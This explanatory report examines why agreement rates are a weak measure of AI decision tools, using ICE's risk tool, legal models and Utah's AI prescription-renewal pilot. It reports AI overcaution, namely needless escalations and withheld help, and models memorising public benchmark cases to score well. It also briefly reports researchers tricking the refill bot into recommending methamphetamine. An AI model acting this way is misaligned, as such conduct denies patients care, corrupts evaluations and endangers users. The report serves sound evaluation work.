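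ICE answered that the tool was mainly meant to make decisions consistent, transparent and aligned with policy, and that some overrides were desirable. That is a reasonable defence of a tool that applies policy, but the recommendations were supposed to reflect danger and flight risk. An override can also reveal a flaw in the scoring. To find out whether it does, the agency would have to compare the officer's decision and the tool's recommendation with what happened to people after release.

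The edits were probably not the only cause of the fall. Koulish and Calvo examined 1.4 million cases and 19 versions of the tool. They found that officers' rate of disagreement dropped from 30% to just over 15% during the year after the 2012 election, while the scoring stayed the same. It rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, again under a single version. In the weeks around the ICE officers' union's endorsement of Donald Trump that September, officers disputed an average of 26% of low-risk safety ratings. Two days after the endorsement, they disputed 53%, although the tool had not changed that week.

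The overall rate also did not show which way officers disagreed. Under the version used in 2015 and 2016, they disputed less than 2% of high-risk safety ratings but nearly a fifth of low-risk ones.

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security attributed the change to an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, so there is less evidence here that officers' disagreement was the reason. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that officers had been overriding well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The share of people ICE released fell from about 10% to 5%,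 and officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before.

A simplified example shows how such a change affects agreement. Suppose the tool recommends release in 100 of 1,000 cases and detention in the rest, and officers override 60 of the release recommendations and accept all the others. Agreement is 94%. If ICE removes the release option and officers still release the same 40 people, agreement rises to 96%. If officers instead defer to the tool in half of those 40 cases, agreement rises to 98% and 20 more people are detained.

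Agreement between ICE officers and the agency's risk assessment tool has stayed high. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining. That figure alone does not show whether the tool had learned from the officers, the officers had given in to the tool, or both were right.

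### Matching a court's ruling

Whether a released defendant returns to court is a factual question. But when a case depends on what the law means, the court's ruling may be the only label available, and judges on the same court can disagree about it.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three language models on cases in which the judges had split. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the winning side slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. Newer models would not necessarily score much higher. The researchers expected a good model to score only slightly above 50%, because the judges had disagreed. All three models agreed with one another more often than with the courts, possibly because they had learned from similar legal texts.

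An overall agreement rate can hide a model's inability to predict disputed cases. Suppose a court is unanimous in half of its cases, and a model matches every unanimous ruling but guesses at random in the rest. It would agree with the court 75% of the time despite having no ability to predict the split rulings. Developers should therefore report agreement on unanimous and split rulings separately.

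In a split case, the label also depends on who was on the court. A model that sides with the minority in a five-to-four decision is marked wrong, even though four of the nine justices agreed with it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases and compared their answers with the votes of 16 justices. Some models scored near the political centre, while a few small ones scored to the left of Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. A model can therefore agree more often with Democratic appointees than with Republican ones, or the reverse, and neither rate establishes that it interprets the law correctly.

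Using models to grade legal reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. It concluded that the AI judges shared a pattern that differed from human judgement.

Agreement is more informative when the answer is in the text. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin et al., 2026) used a language model to extract the legal issues and citations from Italian tax rulings. Two tax law experts independently annotated 20 of the rulings, so the researchers could compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Software can also detect invented citations by checking whether each one appears in the ruling.

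Where the law is disputed, researchers can instead test whether a model's decision depends on things that should not affect it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* repeatedly asked each model the same questions and found that the answers could change between attempts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how easily AI advocates of differing ability could sway 20 model configurations acting as judges. A model that rules for whichever side has the better advocate is unfit to decide cases, and researchers can detect this without knowing which side should have won.

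## The Utah prescription pilot: what its agreement figures show

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved program in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Physicians check the renewals in the first phase, and their agreement with the AI is part of the evidence for letting it work alone later. Published agreement figures range from 69% to 99.2%, mainly because they were calculated from different cases using different rules.

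### The contract

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set rules aside for a company that wants to try out an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains Doctronic's terms. The office, the company and the state's licensing division signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The licensing division promised not to take action over the AI's prescription renewals, but patients kept their right to sue.

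The drug list covers about 190 common medicines in nine classes. They range from nearly harmless ones, such as vitamin C and melatonin, to riskier ones, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the old prescription. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed drugs, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. It either renews the prescription or escalates the request to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the fee is $4 and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear get a free video visit.

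The contract sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision after the fact.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

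Each phase keeps the earlier benchmarks and adds new ones.

| Phase | Benchmarks added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Share of eligible requests the AI approves; agreement between physician and AI; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system |
| 2 | How often patients ask for a physician; how often pharmacists do |
| 3 | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

Only one of the three phase-one benchmarks, agreement, concerns the quality of the AI's medical decisions. A system that approved everything would have the highest approval rate, and the third benchmark checks whether the software works. Pharmacists' referrals add some outside judgement in phase two, but a pharmacist sees the prescription and not the whole medical history.

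None of these benchmarks has a numerical threshold. The contract doesn't state what agreement rate would let the pilot move on or what rate would stop it. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote in its April reply to critics, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two, and that the AI office can cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". Without thresholds in the contract, an outsider can't tell which results would count as failure.

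Some of the reporting terms are better than the benchmarks. Every month, Doctronic must report its agreement with physicians separately for requests the AI accepted and requests it denied, which would expose a system that renewed everything. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of. But the contract doesn't require the company to estimate how many hazard cases the AI missed, grade errors by severity, use outside reviewers, or contact patients to find out whether a renewal harmed them.

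### How the phases changed

By the time the pilot started, the threshold had become stricter. Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the AI could work alone in that class. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the whole pilot would stay in phase one until the system had renewed at least 250 prescriptions in each of the nine classes, for a minimum of 2,250 reviewed renewals instead of 250 patients.

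Counting by class is a clear improvement. Under the original wording, the first 250 patients could all have been renewing blood pressure and cholesterol pills, and the AI could then have started renewing blood thinners without a physician having checked any of those renewals.

For phase two, the reported amount of review has instead gone down. The contract calls for physicians to review all 1,000 patients' cases after the fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, reports that the company samples 10% of cases in that phase. If 10% is right, about 900 of the first 1,000 decisions that the AI makes without prior approval would get no review. A November account still describes physicians checking the next 1,000 requests in each group of medicines, so the terms may not be settled.

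The state and Doctronic also changed which data the company collects. According to the state's public page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, they agreed to collect core safety measures first and add economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on particular groups of patients. That order makes sense for a small pilot, but it means the state will learn about the benefits only after it has loosened supervision.

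### The urgent-care study behind the launch

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, cites one study of how well its AI works, the preprint by Hayat and colleagues on 500 urgent-care visits. The 99.2% agreement on treatment plans comes from that study. The state's Department of Commerce later told reporters that the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

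That description doesn't fit the study, which covered urgent care. Its clinicians weren't deciding whether a patient who had taken a blood thinner for two years should keep taking it. The risks of renewing a prescription, such as declining kidney function or a new drug that interacts with the old one, rarely come up in a visit about a sore throat. Even for urgent care, the 99.2% agreement figure isn't an independent comparison, because the clinicians had seen the AI's notes first.

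The preprint contains less favorable figures that the proposal omits. The language model that compared the treatment plans also rated how similarly a clinician would understand each case from the two notes, on a scale where 10 means nearly identical. The average was 6.1, so two notes could evidently differ a good deal and still count as having compatible plans.

The preprint's abstract also overstates agreement in the visits that a physician reviewed because the top diagnoses differed. It describes the diagnoses as "equivalent" in all 53 cases where the physician preferred neither note, but in 17 of those the physician couldn't decide. Counting the other 36 as matches would raise agreement on the top diagnosis from 81% to about 88%, but only because nobody rechecked the pairs that the language model had already labeled as matches.

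The preprint is weak evidence for or against the AI's ability to handle prescription renewals. A state could reasonably have treated it as grounds for a closely supervised trial, which is roughly what Utah ran. The problem is that the 99% agreement figure became the public argument for using the AI on renewals, a task the study hadn't tested.

### Five months of renewals

In May, the state released the first results on actual renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the main figures:

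- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.
- The first physician to review the recommended renewals accepted 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result.
- A second physician looked at that 9%. Either the first or the second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.
- Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

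The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. It assumes that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| | First physician would renew | First physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Several agreement rates follow from the same data.

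| What is counted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewals, accepted by the first or second physician | 97% |
| Recommended renewals, accepted by the first physician | 91% |
| All decisions, with the second physician's view of disputed renewals | 89% |
| All decisions, first physician only | 85% |
| Escalations only | 69% |

Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, the highest figure in the table. The figure leaves out every escalation, including the 31% that physicians thought unnecessary, and it counts a disputed renewal as a match if a second reviewer sides with the AI. Discrepant resolution of this kind also raised Watson's figures at Manipal. Even if the second reviewer had settled the disputed 9% by tossing a coin, the rate would have risen from 91% to 95.5%. If a second physician had instead checked the renewals that the first one accepted, and had objected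 to 9% of those, both physicians would have accepted only 83% of all the renewals.

The second opinion corrects for reviewers who are too strict but not for those who are too lenient, although the same reasoning applies to both. It is reasonable to get a second opinion on a strict reviewer's decision, because doctors differ in how much information they want and one cautious reviewer shouldn't decide what counts as an AI error. According to the state's data sheet, the second physician usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information. The percentages are consistent with this, since about two-thirds of the disputes were resolved in the AI's favor.

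The table also gives a rough sensitivity of 75%. The first physician would have held 258 of the 1,000 requests, and the AI escalated 193 of those. If only the renewals that both physicians questioned count as misses, the misses fall to about 22 and sensitivity rises to 90%. A regulator might well accept 90% and reject 75%. Which figure applies depends on whether one physician's request for a lab result is enough to make a renewal a miss, and the 97% agreement figure doesn't show this.

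Even the 90% may be too high. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have shared the company's view of what a renewal requires. They also relied on information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate, and people tend to go along with a machine's recommendation. If the AI never learned that a patient had been in hospital the month before, the physician probably didn't either, and the request would have been counted in the cell with 655.

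The rates also pool all kinds of drugs. A renewal of allergy tablets counts as much as a renewal of apixaban, although a mistake with apixaban can cause a fatal bleed.

### Adjusting the system to agree more

The state and the company both regard the unnecessary escalations as the AI's most obvious fault. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, thinks the system has been too cautious, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the office was in no hurry to change it, and wrote in the data sheet that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome". Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

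Fewer needless escalations would spare patients a wait for a physician. But an agreement rate is a poor guide to whether the tuning went well. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for renewal. In 1,000 requests, the AI now renews all 87 that physicians thought it had been too cautious about, along with 30 of the 193 it had rightly escalated. Agreement over all decisions rises from 85% to about 91%, but the number of renewals the first physician would have stopped also rises, from 65 to 95.

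Any such change makes the earlier results less relevant, because physicians gave their opinions on the older version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, raised a related problem in a JAMA Health Forum commentary. As TechTarget summarises it, vendors may be able to change an AI system substantially after adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start.

### 2,317 requests

The May percentages didn't show how many people had tried to use the service. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the public radio station KUER published the findings on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 renewals.

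The AI therefore completed at most 26% of the requests, although it recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Both figures can be right if the 72% covers only the requests the AI decided. If it was still recommending renewal at that rate, and most of those renewals went through, it decided around 800 requests. The other 1,500 or so would have ended earlier, perhaps because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. An agreement rate leaves out these requests, which matter because the pilot's main justification is access and some of those patients presumably still needed their medicine.

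The disagreement rate also depends on which total the 13 flagged renewals are divided by. They make up 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of completed renewals. They would fit the company's 97% figure if physicians had reviewed about 430 renewals. At a 3% rate, an AI that renewed 100,000 prescriptions on its own would issue about 3,000 that two of the company's own physicians would have questioned. Most of those might do no harm, but physicians would review only 5–10% of renewals in phase three, so nobody would check the great majority of the 3,000.

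The pilot may also run out of time. With fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, it can't have reached 250 in each of nine drug classes. At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take almost three years, even if they were spread evenly across the classes, and the contract allows two years at most. Demand may grow, and Doctronic has told reporters that many people come back to renew a second or third drug. If demand doesn't grow enough, the state will have to end the pilot in phase one, write a new agreement or lower the threshold.

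### The doctors' objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking it to suspend the pilot. The members had learned of the program only after it began. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision in which the prescriber reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's circumstances have changed after six months.

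The objection bears directly on the agreement figures. If many patients' circumstances change between renewals, hazard cases aren't rare, and the AI's ability to catch them depends on what it asks and what patients remember to mention.

According to Nonalgorithmic, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, August 2026) points out that public materials don't show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the article states. For example, if the AI can't see laboratory results, it can follow a rule to escalate every patient with poor kidney function and still renew a drug for someone whose last blood test showed poor kidney function. A reviewing physician with the same information would agree with the renewal.

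The article also argues that nobody is clearly responsible for a bad renewal. Responsibility could lie with the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms capped damages and disclaimed any physician–patient relationship. The contract relieves the company of the usual duty to give patients a medical record, which would make a mistake harder to trace.

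The American College of Physicians, which had warned against relying on agreement rates alone, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle but thinks such systems should meet standards as demanding as a doctor's training and licensing. Perrone also notes that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program.

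Axios reports that security researchers tricked the system that powers the refill bot into recommending methamphetamine as a treatment and tripling a patient's dose of pain medication. On its pilot page, the state acknowledges that the system may be vulnerable to adversarial use, but considers harm to typical users unlikely and points to hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. That seems reasonable for patients who answer honestly. But comparing the bot with physicians on ordinary requests would probably never reveal this vulnerability, however high the agreement rate.

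### The state's and the company's replies

Utah refused to suspend the pilot. Its strongest argument was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so patients were getting at least the usual standard of care. The Department of Commerce also wrote in its letter that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions.

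Physician review of every renewal in phase one protects patients if the physicians look carefully, but it can't show whether the AI is safe without them. After about three months, the state reported on its page that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. That record covers the AI and a physician working together. The harm the AI would do alone depends partly on the renewals that physicians stopped.

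The state also addresses the complaint that agreement rates ignore severity. Doctronic rates the risk in each disagreement using a published medical framework. All the cases reported by then fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". This is better evidence than the agreement rate alone, and it suggests the disagreements were mostly about thoroughness. However, the company did the rating itself, the pilot was only a few months old, and nobody rates the risk in cases where the AI and the physician made the same mistake.

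The most interesting defence of the pilot is a comparison with how people get renewals now. In a memo of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes clinicians who approve refills from a queue, often for a colleague's patients, with little attention to recent tests. Telehealth services renew drugs for patients they have never met. A Utah pharmacist can dispense a 30-day emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Researchers have linked about 125,000 deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, though difficulty getting refills explains only part of that. Doctronic at least asks every patient about side effects and interactions.

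If ordinary renewals are that cursory, the AI could make mistakes and still be safer than what it replaces. This is a good argument, but nobody has tested it. The memo says precise data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and the state's page says there is no robust evidence of benefits yet. An agreement rate can't show whether the AI is safer either, because measuring agreement means taking the reviewing physician's decision as correct, while this argument depends on physicians often being careless.

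According to the memo, a record of dispensed drugs doesn't include kidney function, blood pressure or a recent pregnancy, and it may still show a prescription as active after a doctor has stopped it. The office accepts that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it decided against requiring access to health records because that would exclude people without a regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason when they decline.

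Part of its reasoning is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list appears to include some. Levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and metformin, for diabetes, are both on it, and the memo describes thyroid and kidney tests as useful information for renewals. The memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill on the list.

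The memo's other proposals would probably do more for safety than any change in the agreement rate. One would remove flecainide from the list. Another would require patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel to answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver from its terms of service. The proposals followed public comments by members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards and advice from clinical experts, who could identify the hazards from what each drug does. With a few hundred renewals, an agreement rate might not have revealed the danger of flecainide for years.

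Mello's view lies between the board's and the state's. She considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that one approval quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone had planned, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

### New pilots and outside evaluators

Utah has since approved several more pilots, including one in which Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric medications. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, also lists pilots by the companies Nolla and August, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

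Nolla's pilot, which the state authorised in October, goes beyond renewals by having its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must still review every case. They have more to check than in a renewal, where a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug.

The state has also begun to use reviewers other than the companies' own physicians. By August, it had started an independent review of Doctronic's results, and by the time of the KUER report, ten volunteer clinicians were conducting it. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on October 5 that the latest round of pilots included outside evaluators.

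Outside reviewers have no stake in the 97% agreement figure, and they can recheck the renewals that Doctronic's physicians accepted as well as the ones the physicians questioned. If they see only the AI's record of each conversation, they can still catch a drug interaction that the AI overlooked. To find a failing kidney that the patient forgot to mention, they would need the patient's laboratory results or a phone call to the patient.

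## Which measures regulators should require

Utah's contract with Doctronic uses physician agreement as its main measure of the quality of the AI's decisions. A regulator deciding whether an AI may act alone could instead require the following six measures. The regulator needs all six because a developer can improve any one without making patients safer.

| Measure | Definition | Fault of the agreement rate that it corrects |
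|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on hazard cases | Share of hazard cases that the AI holds or escalates | Routine cases dominate the count |
| False-clear rate, with the share escalated | Share of the AI's own approvals that were wrong, and share of all cases it passes to a human | Approvals that nobody would check are mixed with cases that go to a human |
| Harmful errors by severity | Errors at each level of harm, per 10,000 cases | Every mismatch counts the same |
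| Worst subgroup result | The poorest result among groups of patients named in advance | The average hides small groups |
| Human error rate | Share of the same cases that ordinary practice gets wrong | The expert's decision counts as correct |
| Outcomes after deployment | What happens to patients, including harm from delay and needless refusal | The count stops at the decision |

### How developers could game each measure

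Evaluators measure sensitivity by giving the AI cases that experts have identified as hazards. A developer could raise the measured sensitivity by choosing obvious hazards. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but wrongly triaged 52% of less obvious ones, such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Suppose an AI catches 98% of obvious hazards and 50% of subtle ones. On a test set with five obvious hazards for every subtle one, its sensitivity is 90%. If half of the hazards among real patients are subtle, its sensitivity in use is 74%.

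An outside body should therefore choose the test cases and keep some of them secret. Wu and colleagues divided their NOHARM benchmark into public and private cases, then had two models memorise the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a regulator with a private set could detect this kind of cheating.

A panel measures the false-clear rate by reviewing a random sample of the AI's approvals. These approvals need checking because doctors who supervise an autonomous system see mostly the cases it escalates, so their oversight depends on the AI escalating the cases it can't handle (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*). A developer can lower the false-clear rate by having the AI escalate nearly everything, so it should also report the share of cases escalated.

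A developer's own staff can easily skew severity grades, so the regulator should fix the scale in advance and use outside raters. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a scale that other evaluators could copy. Physicians estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose if someone followed a flawed treatment plan. The researchers had calibrated the scale with estimates for familiar clinical mistakes, and the physicians chose first a band on it and then a point within that band.

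A developer could define subgroups so broadly that they hide poor results. Results for all patients over 65 might look fine even if those with failing kidneys do badly. Naming the groups before the study prevents this. But the worst of 20 small groups will often look bad by chance, so each result needs a confidence interval.

To measure the human error rate, the panel judges ordinary doctors' decisions on the same cases. A developer could make its AI look good by comparing it with doctors who had less time or information than usual. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for the NOHARM cases. Physicians who had help from an AI did better than those without it, but still scored below the best AI systems alone. Doctors had originally sent these cases to specialists, so the gap between physicians and AI may be smaller for prescription renewals.

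Outcomes include bleeding, hospital admissions and days without a needed drug. A developer could make them look better by stopping follow-up early, relying on patients to report problems, or leaving out people who gave up. In Utah, most requests seem to have ended before the AI decided anything, and an outcome study should follow those patients too. The American College of Physicians also wants reports of near misses, which are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault earlier.

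Regulators should require harm from refusals to be measured separately from harm caused by bad advice. On *IatroBench*, where higher scores mean more harm, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and Claude Opus averaged 0.16, but for withheld help GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and Claude Opus 0.79. A regulator who measured only harmful advice would have ranked GPT-5.2 as safer, which is the wrong order for patients who needed an answer.

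### A study that produces the measures

One study in five steps can supply all six measures:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the requests the AI would receive in use. The sample gives the base rate of hazard cases and the usual mix of patients.
2. They add a set rich in hazards, which they find by searching medical records for warning signs such as a poor kidney test, a recent hospital stay or a new drug that interacts with the old one.
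3. They fix the software version and run it beside normal care without letting it affect any decision.
4. A blinded panel with the full medical record labels every case, including those on which the AI and the doctor agreed.
5. If the results are good enough, the AI starts to act for a limited group of patients, and researchers compare their outcomes with those of similar patients under ordinary care.

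Step three is a silent trial. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, define it as testing an AI on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in Britain's National Health Service. The software read incoming chest X-rays, but no clinician could see its output. The hospital used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety case.

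An AI that interviews patients is harder to run silently. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with Google's AMIE before an urgent-care visit, and the clinician received a summary and the transcript. A silent version would withhold both until the clinician had decided. Even then, the AI's questions might remind a patient to mention something to the doctor. Researchers also need a rule for emergencies. If the AI detects a dangerous interaction that the doctor missed, they should record both decisions and then warn the doctor.

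Regulators can't expect comparable results if they ask only for "a silent trial." Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that Tikhomirov's team found no clear guidelines for these trials and wide variation in what they measured. Some could compare the AI only with the treating doctor, which would produce another agreement rate. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent use can't show how an AI changes clinical decisions or workload, so step five is still necessary.

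Step four includes cases where the AI and the experts agreed, because reviewing only their disagreements can't find errors they share. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, for example, senior radiologists reviewed a mammogram again when the AI flagged a woman for recall and the human readers, who couldn't see the AI's result, did not. This can find extra cancers, but not those that both the AI and the readers missed.

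To find errors shared by health workers and physicians, Abaluck and colleagues offered laboratory tests to patients with relevant symptoms even when nobody had ordered them. Among 449 patients at two Nigerian clinics, 10.9% had symptoms and a blood test consistent with anaemia. The health workers had failed to order the test for about nine in ten of these patients, and so had the physicians who saw them afterwards. Comparing the two groups' decisions would have counted most of those omissions as agreement.

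### From a hazard-rich test to ordinary use

Suppose the hazard-rich set contains 500 hazard cases and 500 routine ones. The AI catches 450 of the hazards and clears 485 of the routine cases, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 97%. Agreement with the panel is 93.5%, and 50 of the AI's 535 approvals are wrong, a false-clear rate of 9.3%. The agreement and false-clear rates don't apply to ordinary use, where hazards are much rarer.

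Sensitivity and specificity carry over to ordinary requests because each describes performance within one class. Collot and colleagues recommend them partly for this reason. If 3% of 10,000 ordinary requests are hazard cases, there are 300 hazards and 9,700 routine requests. At 90% sensitivity, the AI catches 270 of the hazards and misses 30. At 97% specificity, it clears 9,409 of the routine requests and needlessly escalates 291.

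The AI therefore approves 9,439 requests on its own, of which 30 are wrong, so the false-clear rate is about 0.32%. It escalates 561 requests, or 5.6%. Its agreement rate is (270 + 9,409) / 10,000, or 96.8%. In general, with b for the base rate:

false-clear rate = b × (1 − sensitivity) / [b × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − b) × specificity]

The next table compares this AI with a system that approves everything and with a more cautious setting, which has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 80%.

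| Per 10,000 requests | Approves everything | AI as tested | More cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 300 | 30 | 9 |
| Routine requests escalated | 0 | 291 | 1,940 |
| Share escalated | 0% | 5.6% | 22.3% |
| False-clear rate | 3% | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% |

Of the three systems, those with higher agreement rates miss more hazards. The cautious setting misses the fewest, but it isn't necessarily the best choice. It prevents 21 additional dangerous renewals and needlessly escalates 1,649 more requests, about 79 for each additional hazard caught. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if doctors clear those requests within the hour, but it may not be if patients wait a week without heart medication.

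The false-clear rate also depends on which requests the company accepts. Suppose it adds 10,000 requests for vitamins, none of them hazardous. The AI approves 9,700 of these, and its false-clear rate falls from 0.32% to 0.16%, although the same 30 patients receive a drug they shouldn't. Reporting the rate for each class of drug prevents the vitamin approvals from lowering the rate for other drugs.

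Reweighting works only if the hazards in the test resemble those in use. In the earlier example of obvious and subtle hazards, a test sensitivity of 90% became 74% among real patients, so the AI would miss 78 hazards instead of 30. The random sample shows how common each type is, so evaluators can weight each type correctly. An error in the base rate matters too. If 6% of requests are hazard cases, the AI misses 60 of them and the false-clear rate doubles to 0.65%.

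### Non-inferiority to human practice

An AI may miss 30 hazards in 10,000 requests, but doctors miss hazards too. A non-inferiority study tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the current one. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose the largest difference they would accept, called the margin. The new method passes only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval stays within the margin, so a study that is too small will usually fail.

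The largest recent example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

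There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with the AI, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20. The AI passed narrowly and would have failed with a 15% margin. Sensitivity was also higher with the AI (80.5% against 73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial is strong evidence for AI-supported screening, but it doesn't show that the AI could work alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

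Setting a margin means deciding how much extra harm is acceptable in return for benefits such as getting a renewal today instead of next week. Suppose 10,000 renewal requests contain 300 hazards, and doctors catch 80% of them and miss 60. A margin of 240 extra misses would be absurd, because a system that caught nothing would pass. A margin of 20% more misses than the doctors would allow 72. A regulator might allow no extra misses for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, but could accept some for allergy tablets in exchange for faster service.

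Regulators should compare ordinary care with the whole new arrangement, including the doctors who handle escalated cases. The AI in the example misses 30 of 300 hazards and escalates the other 270. If doctors miss 20% of those 270, another 54 patients get a dangerous renewal, for a total of 84. Doctors alone would miss 60. The total rises even though the AI is more sensitive than the doctors, because both the AI and a doctor now have to recognise each hazard.

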